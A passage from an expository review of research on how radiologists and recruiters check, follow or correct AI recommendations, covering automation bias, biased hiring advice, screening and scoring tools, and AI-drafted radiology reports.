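The same asymmetry appears in *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study in which three radiologists read chest x-rays with AI. Two of them each adopted only 8.3% of the AI's false alarms, but 33.3% and 41.7% of its misses. The third adopted 66.7% of the false alarms and 75.0% of the misses. Three radiologists and a small set of films are too few to generalize from, but the results show how far an average can be from any individual. In the much larger experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of the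 radiologists improved with AI and the rest did not.

The evidence that experience explains such differences is mixed. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, cites a study published in *Radiology* a week after the Nottingham one, in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane argues that the two results differ because of who was reading beside the algorithm. Less skilled readers have more to gain from a good tool. But experience does not seem to protect against a bad suggestion, since the Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' experience and Dratsch and colleagues saw harm at every level. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of their own data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.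 Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

### From test readings to clinical work

Laboratory readings can show that AI output changes a radiologist's judgement, because the same person reads the same image with and without it. They can also show which kinds of output do harm. In the largest experiment, the 227 radiologists were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally reported the same x-rays at Stanford, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. These results are evidence against the common objection that participants do not try as hard when no patient is waiting.

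It is much harder to learn from a test how often such errors happen in a hospital. In daily work the AI is right nearly all the time, so a radiologist may go weeks without seeing a serious mistake, and her attention may decline in a way that a session with 14 planted misses cannot reproduce. Clauser warned in her editorial that even experienced radiologists used to an AI that performs well might overlook a change after a software update. But months of use could also teach a radiologist where a product tends to fail, which the Nottingham readers had little chance to learn. Hospital work also includes safeguards that most tests leave out, such as earlier images, colleagues and, in many screening programmes, a second reader. Trials in screening programmes address the different and more practical question of how many cancers the whole arrangement finds.

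Test results can differ greatly from results in practice, as they did for computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software won approval and insurance payment in the United States and came into wide use. Pesapane writes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit. He blames both the way radiologists read mammograms with the software and the way hospitals evaluated it.

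LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of AI on chest x-rays for suspected lung cancer, provides direct evidence about under-reliance in clinical work. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports that experts reviewed 26,505 x-rays on which the AI and the person reporting the image had disagreed. Staff told the researchers that they dismissed most of the AI's false positives quickly. But radiologists or reporting radiographers also dismissed positive AI findings for some patients who later turned out to have cancer, and these dismissals appeared to be linked to the time to diagnosis.

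When the researchers looked back at such cases, they knew of only a few in which the reader had definitely made an error, although the cases look like under-reliance with serious consequences. It can be reasonable to dismiss a faint shadow based on one film, even if the patient later turns out to have cancer. The researchers want a detailed evaluation of these cases, and suggest that combining the AI's finding with the patient's underlying risk might identify patients doctors should follow up anyway.

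## How people choosing job candidates respond to AI recommendations

A later scan or biopsy can show a radiologist whether she was right, but a recruiter who rejects an applicant has no equivalent check. An error in hiring is also hard to define, because the most productive candidate may not be the one who would stay the longest, and employers differ over which they want.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed human resources and banking professionals for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, so they could not judge how their decisions had turned out. This lack of feedback weakens a recruiter's practical control, because she has little chance to learn when the AI's advice is poor.

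### Substitutes for a right answer

Researchers studying whether AI advice improves hiring need a proxy for the right choice. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used how long new employees stayed. They studied 15 firms that had adopted a job test for low-skilled service work, where the median worker stayed only 99 days. The test sorted applicants into three bands, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper, and its summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), reports that using the test made hires stay about 15% longer. Managers who often hired lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones got workers who left sooner.

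The firms' records also gave the researchers rare data on applicants whom managers had turned down. Managers passed over some top-band applicants one month and hired them later. These workers stayed about 8% longer than the middle-band applicants hired ahead of them. The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers, which could have justified hiring people who left sooner. Managers had formal authority to overrule the test and used it freely, and on average their employers would have done better if they had used it less.

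Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, judged recruiters' shortlists by how the candidates did in a later interview. An AI interviewed 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw the AI's interview report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a score based on it. A hiring manager interviewed every shortlisted candidate without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. The manager passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it.

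That difference is only about twice its standard error, so its true size is uncertain. Two of the four authors are affiliated with the company that makes the AI interviewer, and passing an interview doesn't show that a candidate would do the job well. But the result suggests that AI can improve recruiters' choices when it gives them new information about a candidate. In a second experiment, about a fifth of the applicants who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. Recruiters mostly accepted such ratings without checking them, and seldom opened the interview video and transcript linked in the report.

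In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, and the recruiters had to judge candidates on that ability alone, so their answers could be checked. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was perfect, good or less good, and they knew which kind they had. Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than those with worse AI. They spent less time and effort on the résumés and were more likely to simply accept the AI's recommendation.

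Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter can either rely on the AI or put in the effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. Suppose the AI's output leaves her with a probability P that the candidate is good. If she goes with the more likely answer, she is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. If being right is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking subtracts C from that, checking is worth 1 − C, so she checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

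Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI gives her no information and her estimate stays at 50%, she checks every candidate and is always right. If a better AI moves her estimate to either 92% or 8%, she stops checking and is wrong about 8% of candidates. Her accuracy returns to 100% only as the AI becomes perfect. In real hiring, checking would not guarantee the right answer, which makes the drop in accuracy smaller, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains. The recruiter in this model stops checking because the effort outweighs the benefit to her, not because she is careless. Her employer may value the lost accuracy more than she does.

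### An experiment with racially biased recommendations

To test whether people adopt an AI's preference for one group, researchers can use equally qualified candidates, which avoids the question of who is best. Reviewers should then choose each group about equally often, and a shift after AI advice shows how much the advice influenced them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment of this kind, with 528 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

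Each participant made four hiring decisions. For each one, they saw a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The researchers set this limit, which allowed about a minute for each serious candidate, to match the time pressure of real screening. The study used eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

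Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. Their names and club memberships, such as in an Asian student union, indicated their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. They also discarded decisions affected by a mistake in how often the recommendations favoured each group, which left 1,526 decisions. Every remaining shortlist contained three of the four qualified men, so either the white candidates or the others were in the majority. The researchers measured how often white candidates were in the majority.

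The AI recommendations were simulated. There were six conditions: no recommendations, neutral recommendations, and moderate or severe bias toward either group. Neutral recommendations named one candidate from each group, and severely biased ones named both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates, then used those rates or reversed them to favor the other group. Participants made their first decision without AI, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order.

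| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI favours white candidates | Well-paid jobs: white majority on shortlist | Poorly paid jobs: AI favours white candidates | Poorly paid jobs: white majority on shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
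| Moderate bias for the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and other candidates at about equal rates. The 41.4% for poorly paid jobs did not differ significantly from the neutral figure. Under moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's. Under severe bias, participants resisted the recommendations a little, but for well-paid jobs the favoured group still had the majority on about 90% of shortlists.

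That 90% is the share of shortlists with a white majority, and each of those shortlists still includes one man from the other group. At the exact figure of 90.4%, each white candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance. If a participant had accepted every severely biased recommendation, the chances would have been 100% and 50%, because the third place had to go to someone the AI had not recommended. The participants therefore came close to the most unequal result the design allowed.

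A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates for well-paid jobs still cut the share of white-majority shortlists by 44.6 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias in line with American stereotypes about race and status changed choices by only 4 points on average, but severe bias against those stereotypes changed them by 49.3 points.

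Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more easily notice kinds of bias they already know about. That may be right, but this part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the AI only after making their decisions. Someone who had noticed a familiar bias might therefore have rated the advice as unimportant. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped predict participants' choices.

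Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links, for example, white people with high status. Selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype was up to 13% higher among participants who took the test first, but none of the direct comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant. People's scores on the test also did not predict their choices, so it is uncertain whether taking the test first helps.

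### Bias that one decision cannot reveal

Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Even the severe bias would have been hard for participants to recognise. Each participant saw the severe condition only once, and an impartial system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both from the same group a third of the time.

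Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, interpret the result as a threat to people's ability to make their own decisions. They assume that the choices people made without AI reflected their own beliefs and values. The candidates' equal qualifications complicate this interpretation. If four candidates are equally good and an adviser recommends two of them, a sensible person might use the advice to break the tie, and no single choice made this way would be wrong. The correction rate is undefined because there are no individual errors to correct. The discrimination appears only across many decisions, so a recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time cannot see it, despite having formal authority over each shortlist.

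The experiment probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow an AI when candidates clearly differ, since she would then have her own reasons to disagree. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and their choices didn't affect real applicants or employers. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers removed all dates because people used them to judge quality. The AI answered yes or no, without a score or a reason. However, the résumés signalled race more plainly than many real ones do, which should have made the bias easier to spot.

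### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Caliskan told the University of Washington that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because it is sensitive. Kaya and Bogers had such data for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) because Kaya works for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy and then contact them. Since 2023, the recruiters have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI, which they can use or ignore. The study covers 27 months, in which recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times for 58,765 vacancies.

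Kaya and Bogers measured gender bias by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men are equally likely to be contacted. If recruiters contact 8% of the women and 10% of the men, the ratio is 0.8. To see what the AI would have done alone, the researchers assumed that Jobindex had contacted as many candidates for each vacancy as the recruiters did, starting from the top of its list.

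| Candidates contacted | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, without a recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters' choices from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters' own searches, ignoring the list | 0.813 |
| All contacts for vacancies where recruiters used the list | 0.854 |
| Recruiters' own searches after using the list | 0.876 |

Recruiters reduced the AI's bias but did not remove it. For the vacancies where they used the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 and the recruiters' choices from the list had a ratio of 0.791, closing a little over a quarter of the gap to equality. This is the most reliable comparison in the study because both figures come from the same vacancies.

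Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and AI together produced fairer results than recruiters alone. The evidence for this is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's ratio was 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they ignored it. The two groups of vacancies therefore seem to have differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose any candidates. That is most of the 0.04 gap between 0.854 and 0.813, although it does not fully explain the 0.876 for searches that followed the list.

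The ratio has another weakness as a measure of bias, since it compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation. If Jobindex handled more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, the ratio would fall below 1 even if recruiters were impartial, because most electricians are men. But the mix of jobs cannot be the whole explanation, because Kaya and Bogers repeated the calculation within 87 job categories and found that recruiters favoured men in 85% of them, including nursing and childcare.

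Recruiters corrected the AI's gender bias even though Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for variety, perhaps without realising it. They also suspect the AI had learned its bias from earlier decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, recruiters who judged a CV by its contents may have undone some of the bias without thinking about gender.

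The recruiters chose a more balanced group of candidates, but these data don't show whether they chose better ones. Jobindex rarely learns who got the job. It learns whether the people it contacted liked the suggestion only if they reply, and 71% never did. Among those who replied, there was no sign that a more balanced selection was less welcome. Vacancies with higher ratios had very slightly more positive responses.

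### Why the Danish recruiters corrected more of the bias

Wilson's participants responded very differently from the Danish recruiters. They reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly, while the recruiters removed part of one. In the moderate condition for well-paid jobs, disfavoured candidates were 0.71 times as likely to get an interview as favoured candidates. That is about as unequal as the Jobindex list was before recruiters reviewed it.

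The evidence on whether professional experience may explain this is mixed. In Dell'Acqua's study, professionals put less effort into their decisions when the AI was good, and this result came mainly from the more experienced ones. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. The applicants were members of the public who had done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the choices had right answers, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. One AI ignored gender and nationality. Another used both, and the researchers warned the professionals that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

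The professionals followed both systems equally often. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. Still, the discriminatory AI affected their choices. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

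These results are compatible because people who often ignore an AI's advice, but have no consistent preference of their own, reduce the effect of its bias without eliminating it. Suppose an AI always recommends the man when a man and a woman compete for a job, and reviewers with no preference follow it 55% of the time. The man then gets the job 55% of the time. These reviewers follow the AI too rarely to benefit from its accuracy, but often enough for its bias to affect who gets hired. So even if experience makes recruiters less likely to follow an AI, its bias may still affect applicants.

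The Danish recruiters' freedom to look beyond the AI's list probably mattered more. Wilson's participants had to fill three places from four qualified candidates. The Danish recruiters contacted about 23 people per vacancy, could take as few as they liked from the list, and could search the whole database for the rest. Their searches after using the list produced the most balanced group. Recruiters who can choose only among applicants that software has let through do not have this freedom.

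The Danish recruiters also had no four-minute limit. Their selection became more balanced at each step that demanded more attention. Among candidates on the AI's list, the ratio was 0.650 for those whose entries recruiters saw, 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted. This fits the idea that careful reading reduces bias, although Kaya and Bogers did not vary the time recruiters had. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which the researchers think may explain why the ratios varied from month to month.

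Using the same tool for a long time could also have helped. For vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio rose over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the AI's own top recommendations also rose, although nobody had retrained the model. A change in the people who put their CVs in the database could explain both trends.

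How people respond may also depend on which kind of AI gives the advice. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to pick the four people with a given occupation from eight real biographies, using advice from different models. Participants corrected 19% to 30% of the errors of a simple model that counts words, but 34% to 50% of the errors of a neural network, even though the advice looked the same on the screen. They were better at recognising male surgeons than female ones when they used the word-counting model, but showed no significant gender bias in any occupation when they used the neural network. Part of this may be chance, since random advice also led to a significant bias towards male surgeons.

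The most important difference may be whether reviewers had their own reasons to disagree with the AI. Wilson and colleagues gave their simulated AI a preference that depended only on race, and made the candidates so similar that participants had little other basis for choosing. At Jobindex, the AI's gender bias was mixed with its judgements about who suited the job, so a recruiter who rejected a poor match for ordinary professional reasons could remove some of the bias without knowing it was there. If this is right, recruiters will correct the least bias when candidates are hardest to tell apart.

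## How AI shapes the decision before a person sees the case

The Danish recruiters could search the whole database, but many people who review AI output see only what software has already selected, ordered, scored or summarised. Each of these steps limits what even a perfect reviewer can correct.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. A screening tool forwards 100 applications to a recruiter, 60 of them from suitable people.

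| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded to the recruiter | 60 | 40 |
| Left out | 40 | 860 |

The recruiter in this invented example never makes a mistake. She rejects the 40 unsuitable people on her list, so her correction rate for applicants wrongly forwarded is 100%. Her correction rate for wrongful rejections is zero because she never sees the 40 suitable people the tool left out. Her review raises the share of correct decisions from 92% to 96%, but the share of suitable applicants who get through stays at 60%, and more time or better training would not raise it.

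The recruiter may not feel that she has lost any control, because she overruled the tool on 40 of the 100 applications she read and everyone on her final list is suitable. Her employer may not mind either, because 60 suitable people are more than enough to fill a few vacancies. The harm falls mainly on the 40 suitable applicants whom the tool rejected. Finding them would take her a long time, since only one in every 22 or 23 rejected applications comes from a suitable person, compared with more than half of the forwarded ones. She therefore has little reason to open the rejected applications, even if she is allowed to.

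Ranking applicants can have the same effect as rejecting them. If the tool ranks all 1,000 applications and the recruiter only has time to read the top 100, the other 900 applicants are no better off than if the tool had rejected them. Summaries leave out some of the facts about each applicant. If a summary omits a qualification, the recruiter can correct the omission only by opening the original application.

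### Low-scoring applicants whom nobody reads

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has looked at how employers handle low-scoring applicants. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to *Recruitment Rewired* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley. Employers mostly used the tools early in recruitment, before applicants had direct contact with a person, and often for posts that attract many applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places.

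Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice some of these decisions were fully automated. It describes a manager whose tool rates candidates red, amber or green. She is trained to review everyone and can read each candidate's answers, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

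Two people who apply for the same job can therefore get very different amounts of human attention, although a manager clicks the button for both. The ICO did not study outcomes, so its evidence cannot show how many of the candidates marked red deserved a better rating. Employers also told the ICO that the tools had shortened hiring times and improved retention. A tool can bring these benefits and still leave managers with almost no control over rejections.

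### Criteria and summaries written by AI

AI can also influence a hiring decision by writing the materials recruiters use to make it. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters who worked with generative AI (tools that produce text, such as ChatGPT). The recruiters overwhelmingly believed that they had the final say over hiring. But when the recruiters described their work in detail, the researchers found that AI had often written the job criteria, the interview questions and the rubrics (scoring guides for candidates), and had then summarised the interviews.

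One recruitment director insisted that his team did not use AI for any real hiring decisions. But an AI transcribed the team's conversations with hiring managers, sorted them into themes, and produced the questions and rubrics, which needed little further work. His staff once used an AI-written rubric without checking it, and the seventh item, which did not belong there, distorted their ranking of the candidates.

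An error in the rubric is hard to catch because reviewers use the rubric to judge candidates. Suppose an AI adds "experience of managing a budget" to the criteria for a job that involves no budget. A recruiter who scores every candidate accurately will mark down good candidates who lack it, and a colleague who checks her scores against the rubric will find nothing wrong.

Summaries posed a similar problem. A recruiter who used an AI note-taker passed its summaries to the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the agent did only what she told it to. Giving the instructions is part of control, but she could not know whether the agent had followed them well unless she looked at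 some of the candidates it had turned down.

Surati and colleagues inferred AI's influence from what recruiters told them and did not compare decisions made with and without AI, so the interviews cannot show how many candidates would have had a different result without AI. The influence was not always bad. One interviewee had not wanted to consider an applicant because somebody on the team already knew her. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, she did well in the assessments, and the interviewee hired her.

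### Why recruiters adopt AI, and what they gain

Many of the recruiters had limited control over whether to use AI. One said her company had made using AI to raise productivity a corporate goal for the following year, and that a leader had told every employee to look for ways to use it more. Others feared their firms would fall behind competitors, or saw colleagues closing cases faster.

Applicants added to the pressure on recruiters, who described a flood of applications from people using AI to apply for jobs they could not do, such as a salesperson who wanted to be a content editor. Applicants also used AI to match their résumés so closely to the advertisement that recruiters grew suspicious of perfect matches. The recruiters responded with more automatic filtering, and with "vibe checks" and judgements about whether someone would fit the company's culture. These judgements restore some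 human control, but they can let personal bias back in, as one recruiter acknowledged.

Reports of efficiency gains were mixed. One recruiter claimed that AI saved 60% of the working day. Another said that no company had seen a large rise in placements because of AI, and that staff turnover had risen because candidates who looked good on paper could not do the job. Some of the time saved went into writing prompts, correcting poor output and checking whether applicants were real. These accounts can all be true, because a tool can save time on each application while the number of applications grows.

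The interviews also gave some evidence of deskilling, which means losing a professional skill through lack of practice. One recruiter, who had ChatGPT write her screening questions about unfamiliar technologies, said she was "just reading from a prompter" and would have learned far more from proper training. A junior recruiter was trying to depend less on ChatGPT because she feared being unable to work without it. Others had gained skills, including one who learned to write spreadsheet formulas by asking ChatGPT to explain the ones it produced.

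It is difficult to tell from such accounts whether people have lost the ability to judge or only the willingness. The interviewee who said of a résumé "I'm not going to read that" may still have been able to judge it. The effect on the applicant is much the same either way, because a recruiter who will not read résumés cannot notice that a summary or score is wrong.

### Identical CVs with different scores

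Even a recruiter who wants to question a score may have no way to tell that it is unreliable. The campaign group Privacy International tested this in January and February 2026 by posing as an employer on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Both give each applicant a *match score* for how well the application fits the job. The group published the results that July in *Humanless Resources?*.

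The group created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two of its staff each applied for one of the roles, sending the same CV to all ten advertisements. On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's scores varied less, with eight of the ten technologist applications scoring 28%. When the two staff gave scripted answers to Talenteria's AI interviewer, the scores varied again, from 4.9 to 6.0 for the legal officer.

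Variation of this size matters most near a cut-off. With a pass mark of 6, the legal officer would have passed or failed by chance. A recruiter sees only one score per person, so she cannot know that the same CV might have scored a point higher if the AI had scored it again.

Talenteria let employers set such a cut-off. In a further round of tests, Privacy International told the platform to reject anyone who scored below 6. All ten technologist applications scored below 6, but the platform moved only two of them to the rejected folder. Both had scored 2.83, and the platform did not reject others with the same score, so the employer in this test did not fully control a rule it had set.

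At the time, recruiters could move a candidate to another folder but could not change the score. Privacy International worried that a colleague who took over the vacancy might see an accepted candidate with a low score and assume it was a mistake. Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now override match scores. It said it has also moved from the GPT-4 generation of OpenAI's models to the GPT-5 family and made its scoring criteria more specific to each job. It added, correctly, that qualified people may judge the same CV differently. A fair comparison would therefore need several recruiters to score the same CVs. Manatal did not respond.

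The group also had ChatGPT write a CV for each role. Both platforms scored these higher than the staff members' own CVs, even though the ChatGPT versions had unfilled placeholders for the degree and institution. On Talenteria, the technologist's ChatGPT CV scored at least 4.4, while the original scored at most 3.3. On Manatal, the ChatGPT version scored up to 78%.

The platforms may have favoured CVs tailored to the job advertisement rather than AI writing as such. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that the staff wrote "bare-bones" CVs containing only their education and work experience, while ChatGPT received the entire advertisement and drew on it. A person who did the same might have scored just as well. Talenteria also said that a CV with more of the advertisement's wording may appear to be a better match. Even so, a recruiter who trusted these scores would have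 preferred a CV with no named degree to a truthful CV for the same person.

### How the choice of AI writer affects an applicant's chances

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments on how well language models compare applicants. In each pair of résumés, one candidate had all the relevant qualifications of the other and some more. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs. Many other models did worse, especially when the résumés were similar. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones would probably improve on these results.

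Models also often chose between equally qualified candidates when they could have declined to. A filter that does this rejects candidates because of an arbitrary preference. The recruiter then sees only the candidate it picked, whereas participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues could at least see all the equally qualified ones.

That arbitrary preference can depend on which AI the applicant used. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Every model wrote a letter for every candidate, so the researchers could vary the model that wrote the letter while keeping the candidate and the job the same. Two of the eleven were small models that an applicant can run on a laptop without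 a paid subscription.

When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama-3.1-8B, one of the laptop models, scored 0.53 below. The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the CV, and the models whose letters scored highest then gained only 0.12 points. This is small compared with the average gap of 2.25 points between the stronger and weaker halves of the candidates on their CVs alone. Some evaluators also gave their own letters higher scores, by up to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

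Small differences in score can still decide who makes a shortlist. The researchers ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone and treated the top 25 as strong. They then gave the strong candidates letters from one model and the weaker ones letters from another, and counted how many strong candidates fell out of the top 25. About two fell out even when both groups used the same model. An average of 1.8 more fell out in the worst pairing, where Llama-3.1-8B wrote for the strong candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones.

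Real applicants would not fall into such clear groups, so the typical effect on a shortlist should be smaller. The candidates in the experiment also had not chosen the jobs, because the researchers matched real CVs with real advertisements. But although an interviewer may notice a weak candidate who got through on the strength of a letter, later reviewers cannot recover a strong candidate who dropped off the list, because they never see that person.

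When the evaluators scored letters alone, similarity to the job advertisement counted most, with nearly three times the weight of the next feature, ease of reading. This fits the explanation that the ChatGPT CVs did better in Privacy International's tests because their wording closely matched the advertisement, not because AI wrote them.

Pagan and colleagues compared AI-written letters only with one another. They cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which models preferred résumés they had generated to equivalent human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. Applicants who write their own applications may therefore be at a greater disadvantage than those who choose the wrong model.

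### The order in which radiologists read x-rays

In radiology, a low place on an AI-sorted list usually delays the reading of an x-ray but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a department receives and reads 100 x-rays a day and has a backlog of 300. If radiologists read them in order of arrival, every x-ray waits three days. If software marks 20 a day as urgent and radiologists read those at once, only 80 readings a day are left for the backlog, so each of the other x-rays waits 3.75 days.

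The average wait is still three days, because the software has only changed the order in which x-rays are read. A patient whose disease it recognises waits three days less, and one whose disease it misses waits 18 hours longer. On these numbers, it makes sense for the department to use the software if it recognises a reasonable share of the serious cases. The danger is greater if the software keeps re-sorting the whole backlog by score, because new arrivals can then repeatedly overtake an x-ray with a low score. That x-ray might wait for weeks unless the department sets a maximum wait. In practice, whoever sets that maximum and the threshold for urgency therefore controls how long patients wait.

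### Editing a draft report

When AI drafts the report, the radiologist edits a text instead of writing one from scratch. She can check a false sentence against the image, but if a nodule is missing, nothing in the draft prompts her to look for it. The readers in Nottingham had the same difficulty with unmarked cancers.

Fluent writing might also make a draft more persuasive than a score alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

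AI-drafted chest x-ray reports now contain errors about as often as radiologists' own. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report and found faulty sentences in 12.3% of those by an AI called MAIRA-X and 11.0% of those by radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a larger comparison with similar results. Readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports had missed a finding.

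Neither comparison measured which errors remained after a radiologist had edited the draft, but the MAIRA-X figures can be used to estimate how many repairs would be needed to match radiologists' own reports. Of 1,000 drafts, 123 would contain a faulty sentence, compared with 110 of 1,000 reports that radiologists wrote themselves. An editor who introduced no errors would have to repair only 13 of the 123 faulty drafts (about 11%) to match the radiologists' rate. If she also introduced errors into 2% of the sound drafts, she would have to repair about 31 (25%).

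Reports could improve even while radiologists exercised less control over them. A radiologist who edits AI drafts, correcting a third of the faulty ones and making none worse, would sign better reports than she would have written herself, but she would still leave two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected. These counts treat all errors alike, but one missed cancer matters more than many clumsy descriptions of a catheter.

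Evidence on finished reports comes from Aidoc, which makes a drafting tool called First Read and released preliminary results in November 2026. Specialist radiologists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest x-rays without knowing which their colleagues had prepared with the tool. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the reviewers found clinically significant discrepancies in these shares of the reports:

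| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT scans | 4.4% | 2.4% |

For chest x-rays, that is 15 fewer discrepancies in every 1,000 reports. The blind review is a strength because the reviewers could not favour the tool. But Aidoc has a commercial interest in the result, and blinding does not make the two groups of cases comparable. If radiologists used First Read more often on simple cases, or if better radiologists used it more, its reports would have fewer discrepancies even if the tool did not help. First Read was still experimental when Imaging Technology News (2026) reported on it in June, and the US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared or approved it.

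If the improvement is real, radiologists and the tool together made fewer errors, but this does not show how well the radiologists checked the drafts. Careful radiologists correcting poor drafts could end up with as many errors as inattentive ones signing good drafts, and only the careful ones would notice if the drafts got worse. To measure how well radiologists check, an independent team would have to count the errors in the drafts before editing and again in the signed reports.

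The order of work may matter as much as the accuracy of the draft. Rad AI, another company, sells a tool that writes the *impression*, the short conclusion of a report, from findings the radiologist has already dictated. The company says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that the tool saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Its users examine the image and describe what they see before they read anything by the AI, so they can check the draft against their own findings. With First Read, the AI interprets the image itself, and a radiologist who starts from its draft has to form her own view when she already knows the AI's interpretation.

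## Reading x-rays with fewer radiologists or none

A radiologist who edits an AI's draft can still look at the image. In autonomous reporting, the AI issues the final report and no radiologist sees the image. The systems certified for this in Europe report autonomously only on images they classify as normal.

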